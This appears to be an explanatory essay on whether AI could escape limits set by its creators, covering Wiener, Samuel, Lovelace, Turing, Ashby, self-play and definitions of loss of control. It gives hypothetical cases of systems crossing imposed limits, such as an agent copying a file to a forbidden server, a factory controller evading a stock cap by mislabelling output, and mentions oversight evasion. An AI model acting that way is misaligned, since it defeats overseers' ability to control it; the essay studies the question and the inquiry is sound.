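# Could an AI escape the limits set by its creators?

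## What it means for an AI to escape its makers' limits

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) considered whether a machine could escape the limits set by its creators. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The article, published in *Science* in May 1960, was based on a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI). Those who doubt that an AI could escape often argue that a machine cannot exceed the people who built it, while those who expect it to escape often argue that people with limited abilities can build only limited restraints.

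Wiener argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them dangerous as well as effective. He thought people should entirely reject an attitude he ascribed to the man in the street, which starts from the idea that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into ...". Many people, he wrote, concluded from this that a machine "must remain continually subject to man", so that somebody can step in at any time and change what it does. They therefore laughed off Samuel Butler, the English writer who in the 1860s had imagined machines taking over from humans.

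### Two arguments inside one attitude

The attitude combines two claims, one about what a machine can do and one about where its effects stop. People tend to make them together, but each claim needs its own support.

Argument A runs from the makers' limits to the machine's:

1. The makers lack some piece of knowledge or some ability.
2. Everything the machine can do, its makers put into it.
3. Nobody can put in what they do not have.
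4. So the machine lacks that knowledge or ability too.

Argument B runs from a boundary to obedience:

1. The makers chose a boundary for the machine's effects.
2. They built the machine, or its surroundings, to keep it inside that boundary.
3. What they built works as they intended in every situation that comes up.
4. So the machine stays inside.

Argument A probably seems to lead to argument B mainly because the phrase "put into it" can mean two things. In argument A, it means that the makers supplied an ability. For argument B to follow, it has to mean that they intended a behaviour, which is a much stronger claim. When a programmer makes an ordinary mistake, for example, the program does something that the programmer wrote but didn't intend. So a person could grant that everything a program does comes from its author and still have no reason to think that the program will stay within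 the limits the author wants.

A cheap chess computer can beat the person who programmed it, so Argument A fails, at least for chess. But the device can only display moves. It has no network connection or motor, and playing better chess will not give it either one, so it cannot leave the place where its maker put it.

A program can escape its limits without having any ability that its author lacks. Suppose a program does nothing except copy itself into any open folder it finds, which its author could do by hand. The author runs it in a sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside) but forgets that one folder is shared with the office network. The program will then copy itself onto the network.

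Something close to such an escape happened in December 1987, when a German student's small program paralysed several international computer networks, including IBM's. The program drew a Christmas tree on the screen and sent itself to other users, who let it through by running it. The comparison is imperfect because the limits were set by the network operators, not the program's author, but it suggests that a program can get past limits without outwitting anyone.

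Wiener treated the two claims as one. His main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM, which clearly outplayed the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. The program is good evidence against argument A, although Arthur Samuel, who wrote it, soon disputed Wiener's reading. It is weak evidence against argument B, because the program crossed no boundary that anyone had set and played checkers on a computer that its owners could switch off. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener added that the machine beat its inventor only until the inventor had "learned a little more about checkers". His real case against argument B was about machines that act faster than people can understand them.

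One can also reject argument A and keep the conclusion of argument B, as Yann LeCun does in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told James Manyika of Google that human direction would not limit what AI systems discover, any more than an advisor limits what a PhD student discovers. But he also expects that "we will still be their boss", even when the systems are better than people at scientific research. His reason is that people use these tools for their own ends and will keep directing them.

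That reason supports the first premise of argument B, that people will choose a boundary, but leaves the other two open. LeCun himself noticed one weakness in the comparison, which is that a PhD is meant to make the student independent. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he treated the other two premises as work still to do. He called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with today's language models, whose safety comes from fine-tuning, meaning extra training after the main training. This approach seems right. Whether the boundary holds is then an engineering question, which we can't answer in advance from the relative intelligence of the two parties.

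### Programs that people write and models that people train

Both arguments sound most natural when applied to a conventional program, in which a programmer decides and writes each step. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers of a modern AI model instead set up a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. They feed it very large amounts of data, and whenever the model makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does a little better. The developers choose the data, the design of the network and the measure of success, but nobody writes the procedure that the model ends up using.

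*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example of what this leads to. Researchers examined the internal computations of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. No engineer had designed this method. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers had observed inside it. Anthropic states that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Even with these research tools, a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

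The 1960 checkers program fell between the two types. Engineers chose the factors it could consider, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move, and the program calculated from past games how much each factor should count.

Training also casts doubt on the third premise of argument B, that the thing works as intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had meant to teach it to get the coin, but it had learned something closer to going to that spot. During training, nobody could have told from its behaviour alone which of the two it was learning.

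*How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a poll in which 45% of respondents believed that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and another 21% believed that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% picked the correct description, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. Argument A will seem almost obvious to anyone who thinks a chatbot follows a script, since a script contains only lines that someone wrote. Wiener complained in 1960 that the public's attitude to modern machines rested on "an imperfect understanding" of them.

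The term "AI agent" also matters for argument B. It means a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory store or the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A plain chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent can send an email or change a file itself. The makers' boundary therefore has to cover everything the agent's tools can reach.

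### Three kinds of limit

"The machine can't do that" may mean three quite different things, and arguments about escape go wrong when the meaning shifts halfway through.

An *inherited limit* is one that a machine is claimed to have because its makers lacked some knowledge or ability. Each such claim needs checking, and some turn out to be true. Wiener noted that the checkers programs of his day played clumsily once few pieces remained, because their designers had mostly given them a single strategy for every stage of the game. A program could therefore beat its author overall and still have a weakness caused by the author's design. Argument A can hold for one ability and fail for a closely related one.

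An *imposed limit* is a restriction that the makers deliberately place on what the machine can or will do. Examples include withholding a network connection, requiring a person to approve each payment, and training a model to refuse certain requests. Argument B concerns these limits, and the conditions they depend on vary widely.

The *natural limits* come from physics and mathematics, and they apply to an AI's makers as well as to the AI. LeCun and Manyika discuss two possible examples. One is the "no free lunch" theorems in learning theory, which LeCun interprets as showing that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. The other is the problem of finding the shortest route through a group of cities, which gets exponentially harder as the number of cities grows. LeCun concludes that no intelligence can be completely general.

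That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines an all-powerful machine. But it does little for argument B, because a system that cannot solve every problem may still be able to get past a particular limit.

People also tend to call a limit natural too early. In 1960 Wiener wrote that a checkers player who tried to choose each move by following every reply to every reply would face an impossible task. In 2007, after 18 years of calculation, researchers solved the game by computer and showed that perfect play by both sides from the standard opening position leads to a draw. The limit had seemed mathematical, but it was partly due to the equipment available when Wiener wrote.

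### What counts as an escape

From here on, "escape" means that an AI brings about an effect its makers imposed a limit to prevent, whether or not it wanted to be free. Exceeding an inherited limit does not count, so a program that surprises its author by playing brilliantly has not escaped.

The definition deliberately leaves out the wish for freedom, because it is hard to establish what a machine wants, or whether it wants anything, but often fairly easy to establish that a file has ended up somewhere it should not be. Bengio and colleagues likewise list the capabilities that might let an AI undermine human control, defining each by the system's observable outputs and effects and assuming nothing about consciousness.

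A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines "loss of control" by listing seven kinds of behaviour, including breaking operators' rules and operating beyond the intended scope. Only one of the seven mentions goals. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared this definition with others. They argue that control could fail through malfunction even if developers had solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims.

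Escape is different from harm. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. That is a disaster but not an escape, because the factory did what the owner had asked and he had set no limit on stock. If he had capped the stock at ten thousand bottles, and the control program had kept producing by recording the surplus as raw glass, that would be an escape, even though the machine had not rebelled.

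An escape also doesn't have to be a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that copies a file to a forbidden server, where an engineer deletes it a minute later, has escaped without any loss of control in that sense. People may also lose control of a great deal while every imposed limit stays intact, if they gradually hand their decisions to AI systems because it is convenient. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it separately.

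### "Sufficiently capable"

People often claim that a sufficiently capable AI would escape, but the claim has little content unless they define "sufficiently capable". Stix and colleagues found that some writers tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than humans, and others to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Another definition in their survey, from a policy document called the Gladstone Action Plan, describes a system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". That wording makes the claim impossible to disprove, because any system that stayed within its limits could be called not yet capable enough.

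Whether an AI could escape its creators' limits is a clear question only if it specifies a particular limit and a level of ability, with the ability described without reference to escape. For example, could an agent that does a skilled programmer's day of work in an hour get a message out of a computer with no network connection? Could the same agent make a payment that requires a manager's approval, if the manager approves two hundred payments a day? These questions may well have different answers, and the answer to one is poor evidence about the other.

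Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require. They list several separate abilities, including long-range planning, persuasion and the ability to recognise a test. This is more useful than a single scale of intelligence, on which the chess computer would rank near the top despite having none of these abilities. But their list also includes "oversight evasion", which they define as behaviour that circumvents or disables monitoring. If "sufficiently capable" includes this ability, the claim is again true by definition, unless one specifies which monitoring the system can evade.

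The boundary needs to be defined just as carefully, because it depends on what people have connected to the system and can differ between two systems that use the same model. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

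## The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in

Argument A depends on the premise that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. The best-known statement of that idea is in the English mathematician Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any new truth.

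People usually quote those sentences alone. Just before them, Lovelace had pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was a set of some 295 numbers that three astronomers had calculated to describe irregularities in the Moon's motion. They disagreed about whether 14 of the numbers were positive or negative, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. Lovelace expected the engine to eliminate such calculation errors.

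### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, made the claim much more forcefully. His reply to Wiener appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in". His argument runs roughly as follows:

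1. Apart from rare malfunctions, a machine does only what its instructions determine.
2. People write the instructions.
3. So any intention a machine seems to have is either one that the programmer specified in advance or one derived from those, by rules that the programmer also specified.
4. So the machine has no will of its own.

Anyone who disagreed, he added, had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

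Samuel accepted that a program could outplay its author, since his own had done it, but he denied that it wanted anything, and he kept to this view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on an early paper of Wiener's, endorsed Wiener's 1952 belief that the danger in machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, not from any independent will.

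He may well have been right about will. But the word "derived" in his third step covers a lot. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling program to keep the average wait as short as possible, and the program works out that the average falls if it never offers appointments to patients who need long procedures. The program derived that aim by the programmer's rules, but the programmer never thought of it and would be horrified by it. It is the programmer's intention only if people can intend things they have never considered and would reject. Samuel's exception for malfunctions doesn't help, because the computer carried out its instructions perfectly. And if our stupidities can get into a machine, then not everything in it was put there on purpose.

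### Specified, entailed or supplied

People who agree that "put in" refers to where an ability came from, not what the makers intended, may still mean any of three things by it. The makers may have *specified* the behaviour by writing down what to do in that case. The behaviour may be *entailed*, meaning it follows logically from the program and its inputs. Or the makers may have *supplied* its causes by building the machine, choosing its data and switching it on.

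If "put in" means specified, the claim is false for almost any program that calculates. The designer of a pocket calculator did not write down the answer to every multiplication. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), approached the claim through theology. In the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, God plays a kind of game against the Devil, who in orthodox Jewish and Christian belief is one of God's creatures. The Devil seems to get every possible action from God, so it is hard to see how the contest could be real. Wiener concluded that it is real only if God is less than omnipotent. He then asked whether a limited creator, such as the inventor of a game-playing machine, can play a significant game against his own creation.

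He accepted that, in one sense, the designer had built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But a designer who had explicitly foreseen all its new habits "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation", yet for a time Samuel lost to his program rather consistently.

This inference needs one more step, because knowing what an opponent will do doesn't always show you how to win. You could know every reply a perfect noughts-and-crosses player will make and still only draw. But someone who knew the program's move in every position could copy those moves against it and should roughly break even over many games. Samuel did worse, so he can't have known them.

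If "put in" means entailed, the claim is true. Everything a properly working digital computer does follows from its program and inputs, if we count any source of random numbers as an input. But then another premise of argument A, that nobody can put in what they do not have, is false. People can put in a consequence without knowing it, by putting in the things it follows from.

Checkers shows this well. Its rules fit on a page, and Wiener remarked that even an intelligent child could be in doubt about them only for as long as it took to read them. Together with three short definitions, they fix the result of perfect play from any position:

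- A position is lost for the player whose turn it is if every available move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. A player who cannot move has also lost.
- A position is won for that player if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- Any other position is a draw.

Anyone who knew the rules of checkers in 1900 had all the information needed to tell whether the first player could force a win, since one can start from finished games and work backwards. But nobody knew the answer, because checkers has roughly 500 billion billion possible positions. In 1963 Wiener wrote that an omniscient being would find the game trivial, but that people had not yet worked out its complete theory.

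Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta solved checkers. Their computers worked out the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, and searched forward from the opening until the two calculations met. They had to evaluate only enough positions to prove the result from the start of the game. In 2007 the researchers announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The rules had always entailed that result, so the programmers had put it into the computers without knowing it, which shows that a person's knowledge can entail far more than the person knows.

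If "put in" means supplied, the claim is at least close to true, since a machine does nothing unless people build it and turn it on. But people can supply the causes of a result without knowing how they produce it. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone discovered that living yeast ferments it.

The developers of a language model are in a similar position with their training data. At 250 words a minute, day and night, a person would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words, and developers now train models on many trillions. Much of what a model can do therefore comes from authors who had no idea they were contributing to it. Counting all those authors among the makers would save the claim, but the machine could then know far more than any one person, and argument A would be much less reassuring. The texts also imply things that none of their authors noticed. For example,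 one paper may report that a substance thins the blood, and another that thinner blood relieves a certain disease, without anyone having read both.

### Turing and surprise

The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first pointed out that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too. Lovelace had no evidence that it could, but Turing thought her lack of evidence did not settle what the engine could do.

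He then considered two variants of her objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This raises a difficulty for Samuel, because if a machine has not originated an idea that it derived from what others put in, the same may be true of people. Samuel simply assumed that human beings are different.

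Turing thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, because we can check that directly. Machines often surprised him. He would hurriedly calculate what to expect, assume that the voltage was the same in two places, and turn out to be wrong. He expected his critics to answer that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a man or a book.

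That response seems too quick. The critic can say that surprise reflects the observer's ignorance, not the machine's originality. If I forget what I put in a cupboard, its contents may surprise me, but the cupboard has not originated anything. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) also objects that surprising results are not necessarily creative. Work may also be original without surprising anyone.

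One of Turing's own examples illustrates the problem. He set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict, from studying its replies, what it would return for a number they had not tried. But Turing had the program, so he could have predicted any reply by working it out by hand, given the patience.

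The critic is right that surprise is poor evidence of originality. But argument A is meant to show that a machine lacks whatever its makers lack, so the makers' ignorance matters. If a correct answer surprises them, the machine has produced something they did not have, whoever deserves the credit.

Turing also had a good explanation of why people miss this. He blamed a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone, the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, all its consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He said this assumption is useful in many circumstances but false, and that it leads people to see no value in merely working out consequences. Schaeffer's team, for example, spent 18 years working out the consequences of the rules of checkers.

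### Machines that learn

Turing's other reply to Lovelace was that people could build machines that learn. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He noted that this might seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so learning should not be able to change them. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules that change are less ambitious and hold only for a while. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays much the same while the laws made under it change.

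The makers of a learning machine write its fixed rules but not the temporary ones, which determine what it does on a particular day. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside the machine, even if the teacher could partly predict its behavior. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought this difference made Lovelace's view look strange.

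In 1950 this was mostly a prediction. Turing had taught one simple child machine a few things by reward and punishment, and he did not consider the experiment really successful. But he described quite accurately the situation of today's developers, who write the training algorithm that sets the weights.

Samuel could answer that the weights are also derived by rules that programmers specified. This is true, but it only means that the model's behaviour follows from its training algorithm and data. It doesn't show that anybody knew what the behaviour would be.

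### The Lovelace Test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to replace surprise with a stricter criterion. They thought Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a written conversation, encouraged trickery. Programmers who entered contests based on it knew they were only trying to fool people into believing their programs had minds.

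A program passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke.
3. Its designers cannot explain how it produced that output, even when they use everything they know about its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions. Anyone else with the same knowledge and resources may try in their place.

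The Lovelace Test excludes the kind of surprise that Turing attributed to his own hurried calculations. A program fails the test if its designer is surprised by a result but can find the reason in the code.

Whether a modern trained model passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If designers need only say that training adjusted the weights until the model's answers scored well, they can explain every output, and no trained model could pass. If they have to say how the model reached a particular output, some very ordinary outputs pass. The Claude model that added 36 and 59 would have passed until Anthropic's researchers traced the two calculations behind the answer. After that it would have failed, although the model had not changed.

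Bringsjord and colleagues' test therefore has the same problem as surprise. It still measures what people know, though more carefully, so it is doubtful as a test of originality. It is more useful as a test of Lovelace's sentence, because if a program's makers can't explain how it did something, they did not know how to order it to do that.

In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing says he wants his definition of a machine to include one "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors". He was thinking of engineers who got a machine to work by largely experimental methods.

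### Counting the information

There is also a mathematical version of the claim, which does not mention anyone's knowledge. In algorithmic information theory, the amount of information in a piece of data *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. Mathematicians write this length as *K*(*x*). If a program *p* prints *x*, then

*K*(*x*) ≤ |*p*| + *c*

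where |*p*| is the length of the program and *c* is a constant that depends only on the choice of languages. The proof takes one line. The program *p* is already a description of *x*, and if somebody wrote it in a different language, we need only add a translator, which has a fixed length. If the program also reads some data, we add the length of the data to the right-hand side, plus a little to mark where the program ends and the data begin.

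So the shortest description of a program's output is at most a constant longer than the program. This theorem seems to support the sceptic's claim. It is also a natural limit in the sense used here, since it applies to every computation, whoever built the machine.

But it rules out much less than one might expect. A short program can print the first billion digits of pi, so by this measure those digits contain very little information. Yet a person who has the program does not know what the billionth digit is. The measure counts only the program's length, not how long it takes to run.

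Some mathematical statements have proofs that nobody has found. A program could search for such a proof by going through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, checking each one mechanically, and printing the first that is a valid proof of the statement. The program needs only a proof checker and the statement, so it is fairly short. The proof it prints might fill a thousand pages, but the proof's shortest description is no longer than the program plus the constant. The theorem is therefore compatible with a machine that proves every provable statement, including those its makers tried and failed to prove. In practice, such a search would usually take longer than the universe will last, but the obstacle is time, and makers who find a faster search method don't need to know the proof in advance.

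The limit also applies only to the output as a whole. A short program can print every possible page of a thousand characters, yet most of those pages individually have no description much shorter than the page itself. The sceptic can fairly reply that somebody still has to pick out the right page, and that specifying it takes about as much information as the page contains.

The theorem matters most for facts that do not follow from anything in the program. Reasoning about arithmetic will not reveal the results of a million coin tosses made yesterday, so a machine has to get such facts from data. Turing noticed a similar limit in teaching. A teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments gives the pupil at most one bit of information with each.

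The information a machine receives limits what it can know, but that information can go beyond what its makers know. Turing listed three things that shape an adult mind: its initial state, its education, and other experience. A machine that can read web pages or look through a camera also has this third kind of input. Its makers need not have chosen or even seen the data it receives, and each new piece raises the limit.

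### What nobody can model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith offer a modern relative of argument A. Their idea is roughly that people cannot build an intelligence that they have no mathematics to describe. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning and replies to it. William Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith is a colleague of his. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

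1. AI is the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, let alone a superior one.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and if averaging it over space and time loses information.

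Rapaport's main reply concerns the fourth premise. He says "impossible" can mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems (the epistemic "cannot") or that no such method could exist (the logical "cannot"). The argument depends on the logical claim, which Landgrebe and Smith assert and compare to the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof for their claim. Their evidence concerns "any known type of mathematical model" or "any existing form of mathematics", which supports only the epistemic claim.

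Landgrebe and Smith consider whether somebody might invent new mathematics. They answer that this would take a bigger advance than calculus, and that leading figures, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

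In his view, they come closest to a proof when they claim that even an approximate model must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Such errors do make it hard to forecast a particular system, such as the weather, but a simulation that gets next month's storms wrong can still produce realistic storms. Someone building an AI wants a system that behaves intelligently, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person will say next.

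This is also the trouble with the third premise. Rapaport observes that most AI researchers want results within the range of human ability and don't mind whether a machine gets them the way a brain does. People themselves act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes. A self-driving car has to be at least as safe as a human driver, which is a much lower standard than the mathematical guarantee Landgrebe and Smith ask for. He adds that engineers have built steam engines, one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples, without being able to analyse them completely.

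Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Chatbots now hold long conversations every day, and their developers built them without first writing down a mathematical theory of how people talk. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model of language. That seems right, but the training algorithm produced that model, which the developers did not have when they started.

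## How a machine can do better than the people who built it

A training algorithm can produce something its developers did not have because it tries many possibilities and keeps the ones that work. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, explained the principle in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York on feedback and communication. He asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and published an article on the question the same year.

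### Ashby's chess player

Ashby first set aside machines that win by brute calculation. A designer who looks three moves ahead can write a program that plays as he does but looks four moves ahead, and it will probably beat him. This is unsurprising, because the designer understands everything the machine does and has only made it do more of the same. Ashby asked instead whether a machine that cannot calculate to the end of the game, and so has to judge positions, could develop better judgement than its designer could give it.

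He thought it could, by a method with three steps:

1. The machine generates many different ways of playing, most of them bad.
2. It tests them by playing games.
3. It keeps the ones that win and drops the rest.

The designer of a game-playing machine has to know the rules and be able to tell a win from a loss, but doesn't have to know how to win.

Ashby wanted the variety in the first step to come from a random source. If the designer listed the strategies, a critic could say that the winning one was the designer's own and the machine had only picked it out. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) answered a similar criticism by connecting his imagined problem-solving machine to a noisy vacuum tube, which would supply endless variations that nobody had designed.

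Ashby also argued there that people admire genius for the wrong reason, since new ideas are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings of that length. He calculated that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation, in a suitable code, over 100,000 times a second. A child might doodle it too, but would just as readily doodle cos²x + sin²x = 2. Ashby wrote that with some mathematical experience the child "becomes not more but less productive".

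Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat, which had four connected boxes of components and four needles. When the needles left their central positions, the machine kept changing its internal settings until they came back. Ashby gave it about 300,000 combinations of settings to try, taken from a table of random numbers, without knowing in advance which would work.

### Bigelow's objection

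Julian Bigelow, who had been chief engineer of the computer John von Neumann's group built in Princeton, objected that a random source adds no information. So if the machine ends up with information about how to play chess well, it seems that the designer must have supplied it, and we are back to the claim that a machine can only give out what was put into it.

Bigelow was right about the noise, but the machine also gets information from the results of its games, and we can count how much.

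Suppose the machine can play in a million different ways, and exactly one of them is any good. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The logarithm of a million is about 19.9, so the machine needs roughly 20 bits. If every game ends in a win or a loss, and the machine's chance of winning is *p*, each result supplies on average

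*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is never more than one, and it equals one only when *p* is ½. A machine that expects to win nine games out of ten gets less than half a bit from each. So it needs about 20 games at the very least, however well it chooses them.

The 20 bits that single out the good strategy from the million candidates come from the games. The noise supplies none of them, because a machine that picks its first strategy at random has one chance in a million of hitting the good one, which is no better than taking the first on the list. The designer doesn't supply them either, because he doesn't know which strategy is good. He did supply the candidates and the rules for deciding who has won, which may contain a great deal of information about chess.

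Twenty games is the minimum. A simple machine that tries one strategy at a time, and rules out only that strategy with each loss, will need about half a million games on average. To get close to 20, it has to choose tests that each rule out about half of the remaining strategies. Ashby derived the same logarithmic minimum in 1956. It is a natural limit, and the introduction to a later reprint, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, points out that even a so-called genius is subject to such laws of information.

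Ashby thought the most powerful way to approach the minimum was to judge the parts of an answer separately. Suppose an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. Testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which no conceivable computer could complete. If a machine can find the right setting for each component independently, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

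One of Ashby's illustrations is less convincing. A man who needs a plumber chooses between Brown and Green, the only two he knows, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby called this amplification because a small selection had set off a larger one. But a person had already supplied the 15.6 bits by printing the directory. Chess is a better example for Ashby because it has no directory of winning strategies.

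According to the introduction to the reprint, Ashby connected his question to the argument from design in the 1952 article. That argument infers a divine designer partly from the idea that a machine cannot show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby concluded that a machine can show more if its maker lets it use information from its own experience. In that case, the maker and the environment together are its designer.

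### Samuel's program and self-play

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a working example. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes how it chose its moves. It looked at least three moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score of the form

score = piece advantage + *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*t*₁₆

Each *t* was a measurable feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move, and each *w* was a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how large the weights should be, or even whether a given feature was good or bad.

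The program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had originally given a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. It also replaced features that contributed little with others from the reserve list. Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically, in case earlier adjustments had moved them in the wrong direction.

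This method got much more than one bit of information from a game. Alpha could learn from individual moves and adjust the features separately, much as Ashby had recommended. In the first series of tests, a game lasted 68 moves on average, about 20 of which led to changes in the scoring.

Samuel's program could correct its scores using its own scores because looking ahead shows which pieces will come off the board, and because Samuel never let it alter the term for piece advantage. Without that fixed term, he noted, the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

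Alpha, Samuel's checkers program, played extremely poorly in its first seven games. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Wiener put it at 10 to 20 hours. Both figures are much less than the time Samuel had spent on the program.

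The program also inherited a limit from Samuel. Expert players seemed to use some concepts that he could not define, so he could not add them to its list of features, and he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent features itself. After 28 games it still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a much improved program that still could not outplay checkers masters. Samuel was not a master either, so playing better than him was a fairly low standard.

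Self-play raises Bigelow's objection again, because no outside opponent supplies information. The results come from the rules of the game, which entail far more than anyone has worked out. The computer works out a small part of this by playing.

Later programs did without Samuel's list. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go and began by playing at random. Its neural network learned its own features. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against an earlier DeepMind program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players. The designers' own skill at Go therefore did not limit how well the program played.

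This kind of learning has been harder for language models when they get only a few attempts instead of millions of training games. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. That result is already out of date, because three newer models (two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2) improve substantially over ten playthroughs, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

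### Learning from many people

Even a model that learns mainly by predicting human writing may become more accurate than the people it imitates. It imitates a very large number of them, and their combined judgment can be more accurate than that of any one of them.

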